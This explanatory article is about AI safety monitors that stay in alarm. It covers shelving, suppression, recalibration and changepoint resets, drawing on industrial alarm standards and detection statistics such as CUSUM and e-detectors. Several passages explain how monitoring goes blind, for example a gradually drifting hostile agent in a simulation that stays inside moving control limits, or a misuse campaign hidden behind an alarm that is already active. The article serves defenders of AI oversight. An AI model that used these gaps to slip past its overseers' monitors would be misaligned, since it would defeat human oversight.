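# When an AI safety monitor will not stop firing: shelving, re-arming, recalibrating and resetting after a shift

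## What a persistently firing monitor is and how people respond to it

A persistently firing monitor is an automated check on a deployed AI system that goes into alarm and stays there. The check scores the system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm by a fixed rule, and the people on call then look for the cause. Engineers in chemical plants and nuclear control rooms have dealt with alarms that will not clear for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI developers work in a less stable setting because they often replace their models and their users change, so the normal level of almost anything they measure shifts. A monitor set up for last month's normal level can stay in alarm when nothing is wrong, and people can't distinguish this from a real, continuing problem by looking at the alarm alone.

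### From a measurement to an alarm

The simplest measure is the flag rate. A developer runs a classifier (a model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed) over every conversation and calculates the share it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's Claude models, meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In a trial on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. A first check that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, so the system's operators have two rates to watch, roughly a hundredfold apart.

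Other monitors score the actions of agents, which are models that act through software tools. OpenAI runs one on its internal coding agents. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity and no real conversation reached the highest level. A monitor can also track a drift statistic, which measures how much the data or the model's performance has changed from an earlier period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's average loss since monitoring began, and the alarm goes off when that average exceeds the loss under normal conditions by more than a set tolerance.

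All of these fit one formula, which Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, takes from the statistics of quality control. Each interaction $t$ gives a score $Z_t$. The monitor combines the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$, and the alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\ldots,Z_t) > b\},$$

the first moment at which the statistic exceeds the threshold $b$. The operator picks $b$ so that false alarms are rare as long as the data behave as they did in some reference period. The record of that period is the baseline. Note that $\tau$ is a single moment. The formula is silent about what to do with the monitor after it, and that is where the trouble with standing alarms starts.

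Amazon's cloud service, AWS, advises customers in *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* to record production data over a representative period, including busy and quiet seasons, and use it to define how large a deviation is acceptable. A control chart is a simple way to do this. It uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the baseline data and raises an alarm whenever a new value falls outside $\mu \pm k\sigma$, with $k$ often set at 3. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the same metric can lead to different operational conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. An alarm may therefore result from a problem in the new data or from an unsuitable baseline or threshold.

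Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and its classifier normally flags 0.05% of them, or 50. If the flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a limit set three standard deviations above the mean is 71. The count will exceed that limit by chance on about one day in 500.

### Spikes, repeating alarms and standing alarms

A spike is a brief jump in the count. For example, the count rises from 50 to 90 on a Tuesday, perhaps because one user ran a script, and is back at 50 on Wednesday. The standard remedy for spikes too short to matter, according to guidance on control-room alarms from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is to add a time delay or a deadband (a margin that the value has to cross before the alarm changes state).

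A repeating alarm clears and then fires again, repeatedly. Process engineers call this chattering when it happens fast. ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, treats chattering as one cause of excessive alarm rates and the number of standing alarms as a separate measure. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives an example from a monitor on a live AI agent. One rule flagged repeated boilerplate as a sign that the agent was making content up, and it fired on a star-rating field that about ten of the agent's sources legitimately shared. The alarm would have come back every day, but the developers caught it because they were running the monitor in shadow mode, where alarms have no effect. They fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing.

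A standing alarm is one that has stayed active for a long time, commonly more than 24 hours. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's white paper, lists the usual reasons in a plant: the corrective action does not work, the equipment is broken or out of service, or the right limit depends on the plant's operating state. The last reason is most like the AI case, because in both someone set the limit for one mode of operation and the system is now in another.

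With a fixed baseline, such an alarm will not end by itself, because after a lasting change the level does not return to where it was, as it does after a spike. Suppose a model update doubles the flag rate in the invented service to 0.10%, or 100 flags a day, while the limit stays at 71. Random variation will then bring the count back under the limit on about one day in 700, so waiting does not help.

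Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, produced a persistently firing monitor in a simulation. Five agents built on a small language model questioned one another about fifty facts, ten of which changed over time, and updated their memories. The researchers fixed the control limits using steps 100 to 300. The statistic that summarized the group then drifted down and repeatedly violated the lower limit, although no hostile agent was present. When they instead recomputed the limits at every step from the latest 200 steps, the false alarms largely went away. With these moving limits, a hostile agent that switched to bad answers within 10 steps clearly set off the alarm, but one that took 800 steps stayed mostly inside the limits, and the other agents' accuracy fell and did not recover. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off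 between avoiding false alarms and catching gradual attacks. They have shown it for their own kind of chart, mostly in small simulated groups.

### What a standing alarm hides

An alarm of this kind is either on or off. Once it is on, a worse reading cannot turn it on any further.

In the earlier example, the service produces 100 flags a day against a limit of 71. If someone now begins a misuse campaign that adds 40 flags a day, the count rises to 140, but the alarm is already active, so nobody gets a new page. Before the model update, the same campaign would have raised the count from 50 to 90 and fired the alarm on its first day. The central difficulty with standing alarms is that an active alarm gives no further information, so a second problem goes unnoticed unless another alarm can fire.

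A dice game in NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital staff, makes the same point with a chart where high scores are good. The limits come from 15 rolls of an ordinary die, which score 1 to 6. The next 12 rolls have 20 added to each, giving scores of 21 to 26, to represent a successful new treatment. The last three rolls use a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6, and have 10 added, giving scores of 14 to 16. This final drop is a serious deterioration, but against the original limits all 15 later points fall on the same side, and the chart marks every one as unusually good. The drop appears only after someone redraws the limits from the start of the new treatment.

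Alarm engineers know the problem and design around it, though not always by default. According to GE Vernova's *Alarm Handling in the Multistate Digital Input Block*, a signal in the company's industrial control software, iFIX, that moves from one alarm state to another raises no new alarm unless the engineer has ticked a box marked "Re-alarm". The NRC addresses a related case, the shared alarm, where one light stands for several possible faults. A second fault should make the light flash again even if an operator has already acknowledged the first. Many AI dashboards presumably have shared alarms too, since a single flag rate can combine several kinds of harmful request.

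Standing alarms also interfere with other alarms. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes a chemical plant where stale alarms often filled three or four pages of the operators' summary screen. The operators came to ignore alarms, and new ones were hard to notice among the old.

### Where a lasting change comes from

Most teams will first suspect a model update. The new version answers the same requests differently, so thresholds fitted to the old version no longer suit it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) measures this effect in a system that returns a shortlist of answers and is meant to miss the right one at most 10% of the time. After the researchers swapped the language model for a smaller one, the miss rate was 15.4% with a threshold set on the old model's scores, compared with 8.9% with a threshold set on fresh data.

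The traffic mix (the shares of different kinds of users and requests) can change while the model stays the same, for example when a school term starts or a large customer signs up. Some of this traffic comes from the developer. Many of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from staff deliberately attacking the system to test it. An operator can rarely tell the cause from the alert rate alone. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real conversation logs, found that the overall refusal rate tripled during the collection period. A change in either the requests or the models could explain the increase.

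The shift can also come from the monitor itself or the data pipeline that feeds it. Developers retrain classifiers, edit rules and change what their logs record. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier system had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, more than seven times that of its successor. (The two figures come from different trials, so the classifier may not account for all of the difference.) A baseline from the old system would be useless for the new one. A chart with an upper and a lower limit would fire continuously after the swap. A chart with only an upper limit would go quiet, which is worse, because the limit would be so far above the new level that even a large incident might not reach it.

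The remaining cause is a real incident, such as a misuse campaign or a model that has begun to behave badly. Xie lists adversarial use as one reason for a shift, along with changes in prompts, users, document sources and model versions, and the alarm does not show which of these occurred. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a detector that tests whether a model's stated probabilities still match outcomes. It can fire when the match improves as well as when it worsens, so someone has to examine the data afterwards to see which happened.

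These causes probably tend to occur together. On a release day, the developer may ship a new model with a classifier tuned for it, while curious new users arrive and a few of them look for weaknesses. The team may then correctly find that the update raised the flag rate and, because of that finding, close the ticket without investigating the part of the rise that the update doesn't explain.

### Four ways to respond

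Some responses change the AI system. Xie mentions switching to a fallback and suspending a feature, and a team can also return to the previous model. If the change removes the cause, the alarm clears normally. The four responses below act on the alarm and leave the system unchanged. There is little direct evidence on how these four compare for AI systems. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluate monitoring in live production and 45 contain no formal evaluation.

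Suppression, by hand or by rule, stops an alarm from reaching people whether or not its condition still holds. Until it ends, only other monitors can alert them. Shelving is suppression by hand for a limited time, after which the alarm returns automatically. Grafana's *Configure silences* describes one form of shelving, a "silence", which stops notifications for a set window while the software keeps evaluating the alert. A suppressed alarm therefore still runs and can leave a record, whereas a disabled one receives no processing at all under the industrial standard in OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*.

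Acknowledging an alarm records that a person has seen it. The sound or page stops, but the alarm stays active. Re-arming allows the alarm to fire again. This usually happens once the value returns to normal, which it never does after a lasting change. An acknowledged alarm can therefore stay silent permanently unless the team has added a rule to re-alert, or notify people again while the alarm is still active.

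Recalibration moves the threshold to suit current data. In the invented service, raising the limit from 71 to 130 would end the standing alarm at 100 flags a day, and the monitor would still fire on the misuse campaign at 140. The monitor can then fire only on counts above the new limit, so what it catches depends on the data used to set that limit. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this on a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at a task. When the threshold adjusted only after successful attempts, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing attempts by the time they ended. When it adjusted after every attempt, including failures, the monitor flagged only 29.4%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 8.2% to 0.5%, so a team tired of alarms could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

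In a changepoint reset, the team estimates when the data changed, discards the earlier data, learns a new baseline from the later data and restarts the detector. The monitor can then fire on a departure from the new level in either direction, but it treats whatever happened during the learning period as normal. Resetting too soon can also cause false signals. In the dice game, a character who redrew the limits after only four points of the new treatment got false signals in three later weeks, although the makers were still rolling the same die.

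NHS England and NHS Improvement ask whether a change is statistically significant, whether the team can identify a real change in the process that produced it, and whether it has lasted for enough data points before anyone redraws the limits. These conditions are sensible for a hospital ward, but the second is too easy to meet for an AI system because there has nearly always been a recent update to point to. An incident that began in the same week as an update would also meet that condition.

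## What written standards say about alarms that stay active

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have written rules on who may silence an alarm, for how long, and what brings it back. The best-known standard is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation published in 2009. *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) recounts how it developed into the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014, which then informed a revised ISA-18.2 in 2016. A companion standard, OPC UA Part 9, specifies how software implements the rules. OPC UA is a common language that industrial machines and control programs use to exchange data, and Part 9 defines the states an alarm can be in and the commands that move it between them. Its latest edition, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), follows ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and leaves questions such as response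 times to them.

These standards are consensus documents, and according to ISA (2016), the committee based its revision on six years of extensive use throughout industry. They are therefore good evidence of which rules plant engineers find workable, but not of how many incidents the rules prevent. Measuring that would require comparing plants that follow the rules with similar plants that don't.

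### The states of an alarm

In this model, an alarm's state depends on whether its condition holds and whether a person has acknowledged it, and either can change without the other. The invented service from the previous section has a limit of 71 flags a day. At 50 flags, the alarm is normal. At 90, it becomes active and unacknowledged, and the page goes out. Once an engineer acknowledges it, it is active and acknowledged until the count falls back under the limit. If the count falls back before anyone acknowledges the alarm, it becomes inactive but remains unacknowledged, so it stays on the list and the engineer on the next shift can see that it went off overnight.

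Silencing an alarm leaves it unacknowledged. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA standard, expects an operator to silence all the alarms on a screen at once and then acknowledge them individually. Acknowledging an alarm also silences it.

Some alarms latch, which means that they stay on the list after the condition has ended until someone resets them. The OPC Foundation gives the example of an alarm that calls for a physical inspection. Latching would suit an AI monitor that watches for brief but serious events, such as an hour of requests about weapons that is over before anyone looks. It does nothing for a standing alarm, because the software rejects a reset while the condition still holds. (This kind of reset only releases the latch. It leaves the baseline alone and has nothing to do with a changepoint reset.)

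The operator has no command that returns an active alarm to normal. The only option is to hide it, and the model has separate states depending on who hides it.

| State | Who or what starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The monitor, when the condition begins | The monitor, when the condition ends |
| Acknowledged | An operator | A new alarm, or a timed re-alarm if engineers have set one |
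| Latched | The monitor, when the alarm goes active | An operator's reset, once the condition has ended and someone has acknowledged the alarm |
| Shelved | An operator | A timer, an operator or, for one-shot shelving, the alarm's return to normal |
| Suppressed by design | Automatic logic | The same logic, when its criteria no longer hold |
| Out of service | Maintenance staff | Maintenance staff, by hand |

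A hidden alarm still runs, but the software flags it and displays normally leave it out. Keeping separate states for hidden alarms lets someone reading the list see whether an operator found the alarm a nuisance, programmed logic hid it as irrelevant, or a technician has removed the sensor for maintenance. A dashboard with a single mute button doesn't record which of these reasons applies.

Only shelving has a time limit. An alarm that maintenance staff have taken out of service stays hidden until somebody puts it back. So does an alarm hidden with the manual "suppress" command that the OPC Foundation also provides, although automatic logic may undo that one. A team that marked a monitor as out of service while swapping classifiers would therefore have to remember to restore it without a reminder from the software.

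Older versions of the standards also let people disable an alarm. The OPC Foundation's *Terms*, a list that maps IEC 62682 onto OPC UA, notes that the current versions have dropped this option and that software meant to comply should not use it.

### Timed and one-shot shelving

The OPC Foundation's *ShelvedStateMachineType* defines two kinds of shelving, one of which is timed. The operator chooses a duration, which starts immediately, and the alarm stays hidden for that period however often it goes on and off. Operators typically use timed shelving to hide an alarm that fires more than ten times a minute for a few minutes.

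One-shot shelving has no set duration and lasts until the alarm returns to normal. For example, an operator might shelve the low-level alarm on a tank that is out of use. When operators refill the tank, the level rises, the alarm returns to normal and the shelving ends. An operator can also shelve an alarm this way before it becomes active, which hides its next occurrence.

One-shot shelving is a poor choice after a lasting change. After the model update in the invented service, the count drops back under the limit on only about one day in 700, so a one-shot shelve would last almost two years on average. Engineers can set an optional maximum shelving time, which also ends a one-shot shelve. If they don't, the software starts the countdown at the longest duration it can represent.

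When timed shelving ends, the alarm that returns carries little information. If a misuse campaign begins during a week of shelving, the alarm will be active afterwards, just as it was before. The count will show the rise, but an engineer who looks only at the alarm will take it for last week's problem and may well shelve it again.

The standard lets an operator unshelve an alarm and shelve it again, because the maximum applies only to a single period of shelving. Software that supports auditing must log each of these commands, so a later reader could count the renewals, but it doesn't have to log a reason. Newer versions of the commands accept a comment, though both those versions and the comment are optional. For an AI team, the comment is probably the most valuable part, since it would record what the team believed about the cause when it hid the alarm.

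One rule worth copying is that alarm software must treat an alarm as unshelved if it restarts and cannot determine whether the alarm was shelved. This keeps operators from losing a real alarm, though a nuisance alarm may return.

### Suppression by rule

Suppression by design handles changes that engineers can foresee. Alford and colleagues give the example of a hot-water system that normally holds its water at 70°C, with alarms below 65°C and above 75°C. Every night it heats the water to 85°C to sanitize itself, which would set off the high alarm if the limits were fixed. The control system therefore suppresses the high alarm while the water heats and keeps the low limit at 65°C. Once the water reaches 85°C, both alarms are active, with limits of 80°C and 95°C. While the water cools, the system suppresses the high alarm again and returns the low limit to 65°C.

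The engineers suppressed only the alarm that would have been false, only in the phases where it would have been false, and had limits ready for the new state. Similarly, a team planning a model release could suppress the upper limit on the flag rate during the rollout and keep a lower limit to detect a classifier that has stopped working. Preparing the new limits would be harder, because the water system's designers chose the sanitizing temperature, whereas an AI developer would have to estimate the new flag rate, perhaps by running the new model on recorded requests. Even in the plant, this sensor gives no warning of overheating while the water is being heated. Alford and colleagues also caution that such logic adds complexity and expense, and advise engineers to use it only in situations that need it.

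One alarm can also suppress another. In OPC UA, an engineer can attach an alarm to one or more suppression groups. The software suppresses the alarm when any of those groups becomes active, and stops suppressing it once they are all inactive. This is meant to control alarm floods, in which a single fault sets off dozens of alarms.

Prometheus Alertmanager, an open-source program many software teams use to route alerts, has the same feature, called "inhibition". Each rule names a source alert and a set of target alerts. While the source is firing, Alertmanager sends no notifications for targets that share chosen labels with it. For example, an alert that a data center is unreachable can mute the alerts for each machine inside it.

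Both designs assume that the source alarm will end. If it becomes a standing alarm, the alerts it inhibits stay muted for as long as it is active. Suppose an AI team has a rule that a high overall flag rate mutes the alerts for individual kinds of request, on the assumption that one page is enough. After the model update the overall alarm never clears, so the detailed alerts stay muted too, although nobody chose to silence them indefinitely. A team with a standing alarm should first check which alerts it inhibits.

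Alertmanager also has silences, which resemble timed shelving and always have an end time. An operator shelves a particular alarm, but a silence applies to every alert whose labels match a pattern. A broad pattern, such as every alert from the chat service, therefore hides alerts that have not fired yet and that the person who wrote it may not have anticipated.

### Hospital alarms

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, separates the choice of which signals stop from the choice of whether they resume automatically, which a mute button combines. "Audio paused" stops the sound for a limited time but leaves the light on, and "audio off" does the same indefinitely. "Alarm paused" and "alarm off" stop both sound and light, for a limited and an unlimited time respectively. The standard also allows latching signals, which continue after the event ends until someone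 deliberately stops them, so a nurse who was out of the room learns of a brief event.

For an AI team, the closest equivalent of "audio paused" would be to stop the pages for a day while the dashboard stays red. That seems a sensible default, since anyone who opens the dashboard for another reason will still see the alarm. The states with no time limit are harder to justify, because nobody can look over 100,000 conversations a day the way a nurse can look at a patient whose alarm is off.

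### Moving the limit

Recalibration is not one of the alarm states because it changes the rule that decides whether the alarm is active. After the team raises the limit from 71 to 130, the alarm's history looks the same as if the data had returned to normal. Only a separate record of the change shows that the alarm cleared because the team raised the limit.

The standards deal with this mainly through record-keeping. The OPC Foundation recommends an audit event for every change an operator makes to a limit. IEC 62682 also describes "enforcement", in which software compares the settings in use with a master database of approved ones and restores any that differ. If someone changed a limit from 71 to 130 without approval, the next comparison would restore 71 and the alarm would return. A version for AI monitors would take little work to build, since most teams presumably keep their thresholds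 in a configuration file already.

IEC 62682 also gives one-line definitions of an "adaptive alarm", whose limit an algorithm adjusts, and of an alarm that comes from statistical processing of the data. None of the terms that the OPC Foundation lists from the standard refers to a baseline or to learning a new one, so they offer little guidance to a team planning a changepoint reset.

### Guidance for AI systems

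There is much less written guidance for AI. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, the US standards institute, say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI are at an early stage.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific advice on thresholds. It proposes that developers recalibrate thresholds, baselines and alert triggers at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and significant shifts in the data. It also proposes that they log and validate each recalibration. The paper presents its guidelines as starting points. It cites earlier sources for most of them but none for the recalibration guideline, which is therefore best read as the considered opinion of one group.

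The advice to recalibrate is sound for model updates and filter changes. The team knows when these happened and who made them, and there is no reason to assume that a threshold fitted to the old system suits the new one. Recalibrating after a shift in the data is riskier, because the monitor exists to report shifts, including those caused by misuse campaigns. A team that recalibrates whenever the data move significantly will eventually recalibrate to an attack. The guideline includes no test for telling attacks from other shifts, and it doesn't specify what validation, where such a test would belong, should consist of. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule carries a milder form of the same risk. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, limits that moved with the data mostly missed a slow attack, which suggests that monthly recalibration could absorb a campaign that grows a little each month.

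Sidhu and colleagues are stricter about suppression. They say suppression rules must be transparent and auditable, and must never hide alerts in high-severity categories or suppress new types of anomaly. Taken literally, this would forbid the invented service from shelving its alarm if the flag rate includes even one high-severity kind of request. The team would first have to split the rate by category, which is a good idea anyway. But the ban doesn't cover raising the limit on a high-severity alarm from 71 to 130, which hides the same events. For that, the guidelines require only a log entry and some kind of validation.

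The open problems they list also include how to calibrate detection so that it stays sensitive without wearing people out. They surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and compared practices such as bug bounties, output monitoring and red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), but not how developers handle an alert that will not clear.

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes all ten, including monitoring at every layer of the system, attacking the monitors to test them, and checking that the monitors work before restarting agents after an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators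 should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. Neither article mentions a rule for an alert that stays active. A monitor in permanent alarm arguably counts as an outage, since it can't report anything new, but operators would have to choose to interpret the practice that way.

As part of recovery from an incident, the agencies advise replaying the record of what the agent did to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. A team that has just raised a threshold could likewise replay its past incidents to see which ones still set off the alarm. This would provide some of the validation that Sidhu and colleagues ask for, although it can only test for the kinds of incident the team has already had.

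MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI and to examine how monitoring and logging need to change. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, even a few hours may be too long to shelve an alarm on an AI agent.

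### Where the plant rules stop fitting

Before a plant adds an alarm, engineers carry out a step called rationalization. As ISA describes it, they record the alarm's set point, its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the action the operator should take. This is fairly easy for a tank, which overflows at a known level. The inflow rate determines how many minutes remain once the alarm sounds, and the operator closes a valve. The engineers can also work out how long an operator could safely shelve the alarm.

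The same form is hard to complete for the invented service. The limit of 71 is three standard deviations above the old average, and nothing in particular happens at the 72nd flag. The consequence depends on what the extra flags contain. The operator's action is to investigate, which isn't really an action in the way that closing a valve is. ISA-18.2 has a separate category, the alert, for notices that may not represent an abnormal situation or may not need a timely response, and many AI monitors would probably belong in that category.

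Factories that make discrete items are closer to the AI case. Alford and colleagues point out that a line producing thousands of parts an hour can't raise an alarm for each defective one, so engineers set alarms on statistics such as the deviation within a lot. The people who wrote the standards were therefore already familiar with statistical thresholds. But a factory has a specification that defines a defective part, and that specification doesn't change when the machine does. An AI monitor's flag is only the output of a classifier, which a developer may replace in the same week as the model.

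The rules for handling alarms apply fairly well to AI, because expiry times, separate states for separate reasons and a log of every change don't depend on physics. The rules that assume a known limit and a known remedy apply badly. For example, IEC 62682 counts an alarm as a nuisance if, among other things, it does not return to normal after the operator has responded. That is reasonable in a plant, where the response should have worked. But if an AI team has never defined a response, looking at the dashboard could count as one, and an alarm caused by an ongoing misuse campaign would then meet the definition of a nuisance alarm.

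## What detection theory says about restarting a detector after an alarm

The plant standards contain almost no guidance on learning a new baseline, so a team planning a changepoint reset has to turn to statistics. Detection theory studies how quickly a rule can detect a change in a stream of data while keeping false alarms rare. Most of its results cover only the period up to the first alarm. The results on restarting mostly assume that the detector restarts with its old baseline, which suits a repaired machine better than an updated model.

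### The CUSUM detector

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. The version that looks for increases is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and it raises an alarm when $S_t > h$. Here $z_t$ is the observation at time $t$, measured in standard deviations above the baseline mean. The allowance $k$ is subtracted at every step so that ordinary fluctuations don't pile up. The threshold is $h$, also in standard deviations. The maximum keeps $S_t$ from falling below zero, because otherwise a long quiet spell would build up a credit that a later problem would first have to use up.

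A CUSUM adds up excesses that are too small to cross a limit on single values. If the data are normally distributed and their mean rises by one standard deviation, a limit set at three standard deviations takes about 44 observations on average to catch the rise. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ takes about ten. Teams usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to catch, so this CUSUM is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation.

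Suppose the mean rises by $\delta$ standard deviations and stays there. Then $z_t$ averages $\delta$, and $S_t$ grows by an average of $\delta - k$ per observation, without limit. With $\delta = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, it grows by 1.5 per observation and reaches about 150 after 100 observations, thirty times the threshold. If someone then removes the cause, $S_t$ falls by only 0.5 per observation, so the alarm stays on for about 290 more. A CUSUM that has been in alarm for a while therefore needs a restart even when the problem is over.

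Resetting $S_t$ to zero does little good if the shift persists and the baseline is still the old one. After every restart, the statistic climbs at the same rate as before and crosses the threshold again after about four observations. A correct new baseline is difficult to get, but with one, $z_t$ averages zero again and the detector works as it did before the shift.

### Average run length

The average run length is the expected number of samples before a chart signals, as SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines it. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) designs charts with an approximation by David Siegmund, which gives both values from one formula:

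$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

The 1.166 corrects for $S_t$ usually overshooting the threshold. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $b$ is 6.166. If nothing has changed, $\delta = 0$ and $\Delta = -0.5$, and the formula gives $(476.3 - 6.2 - 1)/0.5$, or about 940 observations between false alarms. For a shift of two standard deviations, $\Delta = 1.5$ and the formula gives $(18.5 - 1)/4.5$, or about 4 observations to detection.

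A detector that averages 940 observations before a false alarm can raise one much sooner. The time to a false alarm follows a nearly exponential distribution, a result that *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* applies to the CUSUM and similar detectors. The chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations is therefore about $1 - e^{-100/940}$, or 10%.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a detector that monitors potassium levels in heart-attack patients. Its average run length was about 180 measurements, which implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. But it fired that early for 39% of the patients who survived. The researchers concluded that survivors' potassium levels also change, though less than those of patients who died. Some of these alarms therefore detected a real change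 that did not signal danger, and the same is probably true of most alarms that follow a model update.

### Repeated cycles of alarm and restart

Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, study a detector that raises many false alarms, and restarts after each one, long before a real change arrives. Their detector uses the statistic

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

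where $f_0$ is the probability density of the data before the change and $f_1$ the density after it. The ratio is above 1 when an observation fits the change better than the baseline. A CUSUM keeps only the starting time for which the evidence of a change is strongest, whereas the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the evidence over all possible starting times. When $R_n$ reaches its threshold, the alarm goes off and $R$ starts again from zero.

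Pollak and Tartakovsky prove that, for a change in the distant future, no rule has a shorter average delay than the Shiryaev-Roberts rule among those that restart in the same way and have false alarms at least as far apart on average. When the change comes, the detector is partway through a cycle that began at its last false alarm, so the delay is averaged over all points in the cycle. A CUSUM instead minimizes the worst-case delay. In repeated cycles it does less well than the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, according to *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013).

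The proof assumes that both densities are known and that the observations are independent. It also assumes that every alarm before the change is false, so the data still follow $f_0$ after each restart. This last assumption matters more for a standing alarm. Pollak and Tartakovsky expect a separate mechanism to filter out these false alarms. In computer security, for example, a second system can compare the suspicious traffic with the signatures of known attacks. The cycle can also work after a true alarm in a factory, if someone repairs the machine and the process returns to $f_0$.

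Because a repair may fail, CUSUM users can restart $S_t$ at a "head start" value above zero, a technique that JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* attributes to Lucas and Crosier. The head start makes the chart respond faster if the shift is still present and has little effect if it isn't.

### When the team accepts the shift

Suppose the team concludes that a model update caused the shift and decides to keep the update. The data will not return to $f_0$. If the detector restarts with the old baseline, the time between alarms drops from $B$ to the detection delay, which is about four observations in the example above. The theory doesn't count these alarms as false, because the data do differ from $f_0$. The team could therefore get an alarm every four observations from a detector whose official false alarm rate is one in 940.

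The theorem also covers only the change from $f_0$ to $f_1$, which the team has already accepted. The team now needs to detect a further change, from the new normal to an incident.

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) comes closer. It distinguishes a critical change, such as a fault in a motor bearing, from a nuisance change that the operator wants to ignore. Both happen at unknown times, and the aim is to detect the critical one quickly without firing on the other. This is hard because the data after a critical change depend on whether the nuisance change has also happened, so the method needs a model of the data in both cases. An AI team might estimate the effect of an update by testing the new model before release, but it would also have to describe in advance what misuse of the new model looks like, which I suspect few teams could do.

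### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes the need to know the baseline distribution exactly. The monitoring team specifies only a class of acceptable behavior. For a flag rate, the class could contain every stream in which the expected rate on each day, given what came before, is at most 0.05%, even if it varies from day to day.

An e-detector is a statistic $M_t$ that is never negative and satisfies

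$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for deciding when to stop, and for every distribution in the class. If the alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches a threshold $A$, the average run length without a change is at least $A$. The proof takes one line. At the alarm, $M_\tau$ is at least $A$, so $A \le E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$.

The intuition comes from a betting game in which a new gambler arrives at each observation with one dollar and starts betting that the data have left the class. While the data stay in the class, the bets are fair or worse, so after $t$ observations the gamblers have brought $t$ dollars and hold at most $t$ on average. Reaching a total of $1,000 takes them at least 1,000 observations on average. Once the data leave the class, the gamblers can make favorable bets and their winnings compound.

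Shin and colleagues tried this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had played badly in the 2010–11 season. Their acceptable class was an average score difference of −1 point or lower, and they set the threshold at 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The detector fired during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The researchers chose this example partly because the team's results varied too much for past records to give a sound basis for a threshold, and AI teams have much the same problem.

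The bound on false alarms holds for finite amounts of data and does not require independent observations. The bounds on detection delay need stronger assumptions, typically that the data after the change are independent draws from one distribution. After a restart, the bound on false alarms applies again if the new data belong to the class of distributions that the detector treats as normal. If the team has just accepted a shift that took the data out of that class, the bound does not apply, and the detector will keep firing as any other detector would.

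The team can define a new class with a higher ceiling, but if it sets the ceiling at the average flag rate from a learning window, the true rate will be above the ceiling about half the time, and then the bound doesn't apply. Setting the ceiling at the top of a confidence interval makes this less likely, but the detector will then miss small incidents. The team also can't use the mathematics to decide whether the ceiling is acceptable in the ordinary sense, because a class that includes an ongoing misuse campaign is mathematically as valid as any other.

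Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove the need to specify a baseline. "No change" means that all observations since the start come from the same distribution, whatever it is. The detector compares the data with every candidate for that distribution and fires only when the evidence against all of them is strong. A team could restart it after an accepted shift without specifying a new baseline class, and the bound on false alarms would hold as long as the new level was stable.

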